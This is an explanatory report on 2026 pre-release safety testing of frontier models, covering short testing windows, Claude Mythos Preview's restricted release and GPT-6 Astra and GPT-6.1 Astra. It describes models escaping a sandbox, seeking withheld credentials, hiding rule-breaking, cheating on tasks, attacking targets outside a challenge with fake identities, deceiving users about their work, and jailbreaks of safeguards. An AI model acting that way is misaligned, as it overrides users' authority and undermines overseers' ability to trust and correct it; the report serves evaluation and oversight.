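| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
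| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures do not show a steady decline, and they cover different kinds of test. But they are all short by the standards that regulators and testers have set. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the risks it covers. Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had eight days, six of them weekdays. OpenAI released the model two weeks after that access ended, so the launch date alone does not explain why it ended when it did.

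Complaints about short testing windows go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, 2025, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person who knew about the testing of o3, then unreleased: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and by the same account they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. That is probably the best argument for a long window, although it comes from an unnamed source and concerns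 a model that testers were still learning how to examine.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former employee had called it bad practice to test checkpoints (versions saved during development) instead of the finished model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that o3's outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR's two or three weeks on o3 suggest that "just days" did not describe every tester's experience, though they are still far short of six months.

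### What a short window rules out

A re-test can only start once the developer has finished the repair, so it comes at the end of the schedule, and any delay shortens the time left for it. AISI had months for its repeated tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, but a single faulty set-up prevented the re-test of GPT-5.5.

Faulty set-ups are fairly common, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much testing time they can take up. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, it learned that the second one was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. The stated window was two weeks, but METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, only two days after the warning. All the results in the published report date from after the warning,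 except those labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. Testers make errors too. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, meant to run some cyber evaluations without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models go online.

Testers with little time may also never test the released version. The two checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. Results can change between checkpoints. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, it received a newer checkpoint, which got stronger cyber results and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. OpenAI may be right that its checkpoints barely change, but a tester can't confirm that without running the final one.

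Limited time also restricts testing on long tasks. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR ran each project three times with the early checkpoint and twice with the later one, and the model failed all ten attempts. METR also had very few tasks of that length, so time was not the only constraint. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

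More testing time would not solve every problem, and better tasks would have helped more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.5. METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

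### Access and the right to publish

AISI and CAISI each had a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals for their capability tests. SecureBio tested the model without OpenAI's biological content filters, but the model could still refuse, and it did so too often on a protein-design test for SecureBio to conclude much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version without the trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version usually got past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The safeguarded version refused the task outright, so testing it alone would not have revealed this ability.

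Testing the safeguards, by contrast, requires every protection to be running as it will for customers. SecureBio did not have this setup for GPT-5.5, so it could not judge how well the released model would refuse. Three of its biologists spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the checkpoints, but they did not test systematically for jailbreaks.

To answer some questions, outside testers need access to the developer as well as the model. METR asked OpenAI whether it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in ways that would teach it to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI's staff knew of evidence against METR's results. OpenAI gave reassuring answers, which METR assumed were true without verifying them. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm"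 because validation would require deep access to internal systems.

Testers also need to be able to publish what they find. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted: details of the questions to OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR asks readers not to treat its reports as robust oversight.

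Under SecureBio's firmer terms, developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes its own report where it can, so that a company's summary is not the only account. For GPT-5.5, the two accounts differ in at least one place. SecureBio wrote that the model consistently refused in-depth help with high-risk requests, but added that "refusals could be weakened by varying prompt construction". OpenAI's system card includes nearly the same paragraph without that warning. The omission may be innocent, and the card keeps SecureBio's statement that it had not tested systematically for jailbreaks, but a reader of the card alone would not learn that SecureBio had seen refusals weaken.

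### Automated testing and work after release

OpenAI's case for short testing windows is that software now does much of the testing and that testing continues after launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to continue automated red-teaming while people used the model, and promised to reproduce, fix and re-test the jailbreaks they reported. The argument is persuasive for a model that OpenAI hosts itself, and no team of people could try as many attacks in eight days as the automated search did.

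GPT-5.5 only partly supports this case. OpenAI's tests for that model included a benchmark in which attackers adapt and escalate over a conversation, but AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak in six hours, so automation had not made them redundant. The search for GPT-5.6 may catch more, because it came two months later and was part of what OpenAI called its most intensive safeguard testing so far.

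The work after release did not clearly close the gap either. OpenAI launched a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks with GPT-5.5, but it covered biology, and the safeguards AISI had broken were for cyber. A week after the launch, AISI's published account still contained no verification of the repair. A company also cannot check its own repair independently, however much computing power it uses. OpenAI itself values outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

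Releasing a model in stages gives outside testers more time. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026 and kept testing it during the preview. After this release, SecureBio ran a test of biology safeguards whose results it had been unable to interpret for GPT-5.5. The model answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A company that gets such a result during a preview can still strengthen the safeguards before it releases the model to everyone.

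## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general release

On April 7, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. Like GPT-5.5, the model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic decided to give access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It still published a full system card, the first time it had done so for a model it was not releasing to the public.

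Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company withheld the model largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require this. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover remained low. The company therefore made the decision outside that policy, and no written rule set how good the safeguards had to be before it could lift the restriction.

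### What the cyber tests found

Most of Anthropic's benchmarks had become too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 Cybench hacking challenges that the company ran, on each of ten attempts. On benchmarks built from known flaws, a model may also succeed by remembering a published solution. Anthropic's red team avoided this problem by searching for zero-days, flaws that the software's developers do not yet know about.

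To test the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026) put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it work alone. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

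To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of it. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for one and had a complete exploit by the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called this skill a primary reason for the restricted release. They were most worried that the model could combine weaknesses into complete attacks.

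The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on two simulated networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 20-hour company attack that AISI also used to test GPT-5.5, and did so in three of ten attempts. It did not finish Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems.

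| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 (predecessor) | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Fully patched open-source programs taken over completely, in about 7,000 single runs | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

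The 181 Firefox exploits are good evidence that the model can exploit bugs reliably, but they are less alarming than they look. Nearly all of them relied on the same two bugs, and the model attacked a copy of the browser's engine without the sandbox and other layers that protect real users. With those two bugs removed, it still beat the older models.

AISI's networks were also easier than real ones, since besides lacking active defenders they carried no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, these first results, from an early version, understated the model that Anthropic's partners received. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according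 to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Outsiders could not check most of the zero-days, because over 99% of them were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents they kept secret. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. If the document matched its hash, that would prove Anthropic had it in April.

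### Incidents inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using early versions on February 24. Because the model had improved so much during training, the company first held it back from internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team checked whether it might damage Anthropic's systems. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Later monitoring revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning kinds of behaviour, partly because its tests did not reproduce the long working sessions where this behaviour appeared.

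In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a restricted computer and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld, or shut down other people's evaluation jobs despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then appeared to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

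Anthropic does not give these incidents as its reason for withholding the model, though Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* connects reports that the model masked its intent with the question of whether to release it widely. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour comes closest to what the company intends. The system card compares it to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients trust the expert with harder climbs.

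In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and concludes that the same rigour would not be enough for a more capable model. Limiting outside access did little to reduce this risk, because the incidents happened during testing and internal use, and Anthropic continued to use the model heavily. In light of the findings, Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

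### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and its terms restricted use to cybersecurity.

Inside the programme, Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not use its classifiers to block requests, because defenders need to do things that look like attacks. It planned to block many of the same requests in any public model with similar skills. Vetting users therefore replaced one of the usual safeguards, and the arrangement's safety depended on how well the partners controlled their own access.

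The choice of users soon became a political matter. By mid-April, the US Treasury, US intelligence agencies and British financial regulators were seeking access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei heads to the White House* (2026). At the end of the month, the White House opposed a plan to add roughly 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. It objected because of security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others.

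| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Cybersecurity only, with monitoring but no blocking |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first |
| June 9 | The public, through Claude Fable 5, a guarded model from the same line | Safeguards restricted what users could do |
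| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify | Three tiers of access, with reduced blocking |

### What defenders did with it

The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

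Anthropic reports that the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in the company's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers, most of them at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. In April, Anthropic had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may have differed in ways other than size, but the larger one suggests that the model fairly often overrates the flaws it labels high or critical.

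Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and could confirm patches for 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The main benefit of restricted release is time for defenders to prepare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. Their software serves a great many people, so the head start had some value, but most defenders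 had to prepare with weaker models.

### Caution, marketing or scarce computing power

Some observers doubted that caution was the whole explanation. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with cynics who see Anthropic's announcements as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and noted that a public version with safeguards followed only two months later. More awkwardly, Anthropic wrote on June 2 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, then released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, or Anthropic's standard may have been lower than its language had suggested. *Behold Mythos!* describes the limits on Fable 5's users as unprecedented, which fits the first explanation better.

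The best reply to the marketing charge comes from Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had objected that GPT-5.5 was just as good and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes much of this apparent parity to tests of the early version of Mythos Preview and to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, up from one before its launch. The early version of Mythos Preview also finished it three times, and the later version six times.

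Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

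The charge of exaggeration is therefore more plausible for the thousands of discoveries featured in Anthropic's announcement than for the exploit-writing that Cheng and colleagues gave as a main reason for the restriction, though even an accurate warning can also be good advertising.

The other suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and other officials believed the company had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither side was neutral, as the White House and Anthropic had only recently begun to repair relations after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, according to The Star's *White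 House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic's reply also concerned access for a few dozen more organisations, and serving the public would take far more computing power.

Computing capacity can affect a company's release decision even when the company has enough chips to serve the model. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the real cost of computing power to large cloud companies is whatever else they could have done with it. By the same logic, Anthropic might have been able to serve Mythos Preview widely but had better uses for the capacity.

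All three motives could have played a part, but they would have led to different outcomes. If chips were the main limit, Anthropic would likely have widened access as it gained capacity, and rationed harmless uses as strictly as hacking. If safeguards were the limit, it would likely have widened access once they passed red-teaming. The public release in June is evidence against a severe and lasting shortage of chips, although Anthropic could have gained capacity in the meantime. Its internal records could probably settle the matter, especially if they showed that it had planned a general release and cancelled it after seeing the cyber results.

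Outsiders can test the marketing explanation more easily. Once Anthropic publishes the documents whose hashes it has released, researchers could give Opus 4.6 the same unpatched code and the same budget. If the older model found most of the same flaws, that would mean Anthropic had overstated how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them, though it would not by itself show why Anthropic withheld the model.

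## GPT-6 Astra released late, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, after about four weeks of extra work on safeguards. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of its behaviour. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra, but nearly everything the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from one OpenAI manager.

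### From the warning to the release

OpenAI started slowing its research and training before it announced any concern about Astra's rating. Agents running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the attack, and OpenAI deactivated it. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused research in which its leading models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and it reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

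On August 7, OpenAI announced that, after recent internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber ability. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said that the company had voluntarily told the government of the delay.

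On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the restart is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra was ready. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model two days later.

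OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The planned launch date was not public, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. OpenAI had never before needed safeguards for a Critical model, but it strengthened, tested and approved them quickly, within 27 days of the warning. The promised update to its Preparedness Framework was still to come at that point.

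### The evidence for a Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. During that test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

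Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In tests by Irregular, the outside security company, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. The Critical definition requires success against hardened systems, so a sceptic in September could reasonably have called the rating cautious.

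Later evidence supports OpenAI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both Astra models did original security research to get through.

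AISI switched off the safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Despite these limits, AISI says the result supports the Critical rating for both models. This confirmation came almost three months after the release, so OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty before adding protections.

### Which finding led to which protection

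OpenAI was worried that a criminal could use such a model to attack well-protected systems, or that the model could take seriously harmful actions nobody had authorised. The second risk also exists inside the company before any customer has access.

| Finding | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test | Isolated research work from the internet, monitored tool-using training and tests of its stronger models, and demanded more evidence of good behaviour during training |
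| Astra might have Critical cyber ability | Encrypted the stored model, monitored all its tool use inside the company, and required it to pass behaviour tests before staff could use it |
| Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws | Trained it to refuse more cyber requests, set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky, and kept the most advanced cyber work for selected testers |
| A skilled model could also cause harm unprompted | Extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of tools, so that software could pause or stop a task |

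The first two rows overlap in time, and OpenAI sometimes describes them together, but the two-week training pause belongs to the first and was not a consequence of the Critical rating.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, though the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that OpenAI wrote the prompts in one such set to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts in that set from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

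OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to give paying users and developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the public version refuses to write demonstration attack code and that company accounts cannot use it until an administrator switches it on. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

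Anthropic had a similar finding in April and did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld some of its abilities. This lets far more people benefit from the model, but it relies more on the safeguards, because anyone with an account can try to break them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sell the withheld abilities to defenders, because it considers those sales a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

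### How Astra behaved in tests

Most of the system card's new tests concern the model's own conduct. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and lower figures are better in every row.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
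| Attacked a forbidden target during an extremely hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the standard instructions for users | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in other material, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
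| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

Astra did better than Sol on every measure listed, and OpenAI, Apollo Research and the AI security testing company Gray Swan all found improvements. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better in tests. Sol also depended much more on its instructions in the office simulation. Removing the standard rules on when to ask for approval raised its rate of unintended outcomes from 8.0% to 18.8%, but raised Astra's only from 3.0% to 3.4%.

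The replayed coding tasks are probably the most realistic of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI took real conversations between its employees and its coding tool, let each model write the next turn, and had a monitor grade the result from 0 to 4 for severity. Software simulated the tools' responses. A grade of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without asking the user. In another, Astra gave an automated helper far broader permissions than the job required. Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

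Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion expressed in the written reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

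Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

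AISI's pre-release test produced the most uncomfortable result. The test was inspired by real cases in which models had attacked open-source projects, including one in which an agent invented identities to get malicious code accepted. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the challenge, so nobody could be harmed.

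Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for an outside project, created fake identities, and made honest contributions first to gain the developers' trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

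These results cast doubt on any simple claim that Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI reported in its launch post that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. That was true of OpenAI's test, which used two planted targets, but AISI found the same general fault in about one in eight runs of a different set-up. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted its mistakes, so it might act differently against real targets. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping, so a model's stated suspicion gives little assurance that it would stay within its limits against real targets. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

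AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research in a simulated company and found none. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed less to its monitors than Sol's did, but said the better behaviour results gave it the confidence to release the model.

### The corrections of September 9

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's account of these tests. According to the change log, the revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built only after training ended and how the test with planted targets related to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model can do well on a test simply by having trained on something similar. OpenAI says that it did not train Astra on copies of the planted-target test, but that it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

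The company also added warnings to the card, which now states that the absence of failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it against the remaining failures and the signs of test awareness. The summary at the top of the card now includes a sentence about those limitations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated September 3, contains the same paragraph without that sentence, so the first readers probably saw the claim that Astra was "better aligned" with less of a caveat.

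OpenAI also revised its discussion of cases in which a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it. The company clarified that it could count only reasoning the model wrote down, removed a chart comparing models "to reduce confusion", and added examples.

The September 9 log records a change in what OpenAI told readers to conclude from the scores, but no change in the scores themselves. For most readers, the conclusions are the more important part. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some numbers after finding a faulty set-up in its health tests, and added results from updated versions of several behaviour tests.

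Figures that were never corrected also varied between documents. For the planted-target test, OpenAI gave Sol's rate of overstepping as 56% on September 1, 55.4% in the card and 48% in the launch post. The lower figure may come from a different setting or definition, and Astra's result was zero in all three. A journalist comparing the models on launch day could have used any of these figures. A change log shows readers that the card has changed, but articles written in the first six days keep the old figures unless someone updates them, so anyone citing a system card should give the date of the version.

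### GPT-6.1 Astra and its one named source

OpenAI has not published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal broke the story on September 28, and later accounts drew mostly on his article and on statements by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) cites an interview in which Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely. The first was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would proceed without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

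Jain's on-the-record remarks elsewhere are consistent with this. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". In a statement to the media, Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes her on the difficulty of finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness".

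Other details in the Journal article are less clearly sourced. Zeff credits the safety concerns to researchers who raised them during internal testing, but his opening paragraphs do not name any. He gives no separate source for the planned October launch, or for the report that the model was better at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. These details may also have come from Jain. They are plausible, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, but they are not as well sourced as her direct statements.

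Reuters relayed the story and credited the Journal in its headline, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) credits the Journal in its first sentence. All three outlets' stories therefore come from one piece of reporting.

Some retellings went further than Jain had. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised the Journal's report as showing that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Zeff's opening account concerns honesty towards users and does not mention cheating. Pearl concluded from the same report that OpenAI had simply declined to ship a faulty product. Without test results, readers had little basis for choosing between the two versions.

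OpenAI has not published the results that would settle the matter:

- how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions or exceeded its authority, and in how many runs
- which tests it failed, and how GPT-6 Astra scored on the same ones
- what score would have met the company's bar
- whether AISI or any other outside tester examined the model, and what they found

In late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, none about GPT-6.1 Astra. The list also lacked GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already out, so the omission proves little. But Anthropic showed in April that a company can publish a full card for a model it withholds from the public.

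The most important missing information is how GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been selling over the summer. GPT-6 Astra had scored much better than Sol, so GPT-6.1 could have regressed and still behaved better than Sol. If it did, OpenAI had raised its release standard a good deal within a few months. If GPT-6.1 was worse than Sol, the decision to drop it was much easier. OpenAI could show which was true by publishing GPT-6.1's scores on the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, and this would not help attackers.

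### Why OpenAI guarded one model and dropped the other

Astra's Critical rating measured what the model could do, and OpenAI could leave that ability in place while controlling who used it and for what. GPT-6.1's failures, by contrast, were in how it behaved toward the people it worked for. Vetting customers does not protect an honest customer from an agent that gives a false account of its work.

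Monitoring could have caught some of those failures, and OpenAI already had a monitor running for Astra. But the company treats monitoring as a second line of defence that cannot replace good behaviour in the model. OpenAI also argues that a model that misrepresents its work makes it harder for people to supervise it. Fixing this would have required further training, and the company chose to put that effort into later models instead.

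The two findings may also have been worse together. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on evidence that the model respected limits, because a model that is very skilled at hacking and ignores limits is dangerous even without a malicious user. GPT-6.1 presumably had similar skills, though OpenAI has not published a cyber rating for it. If so, its tendency to push ahead would have undermined an argument OpenAI had relied on only weeks earlier. This is an inference about the company's reasoning, since Jain does not mention the Preparedness Framework in the quoted remarks.

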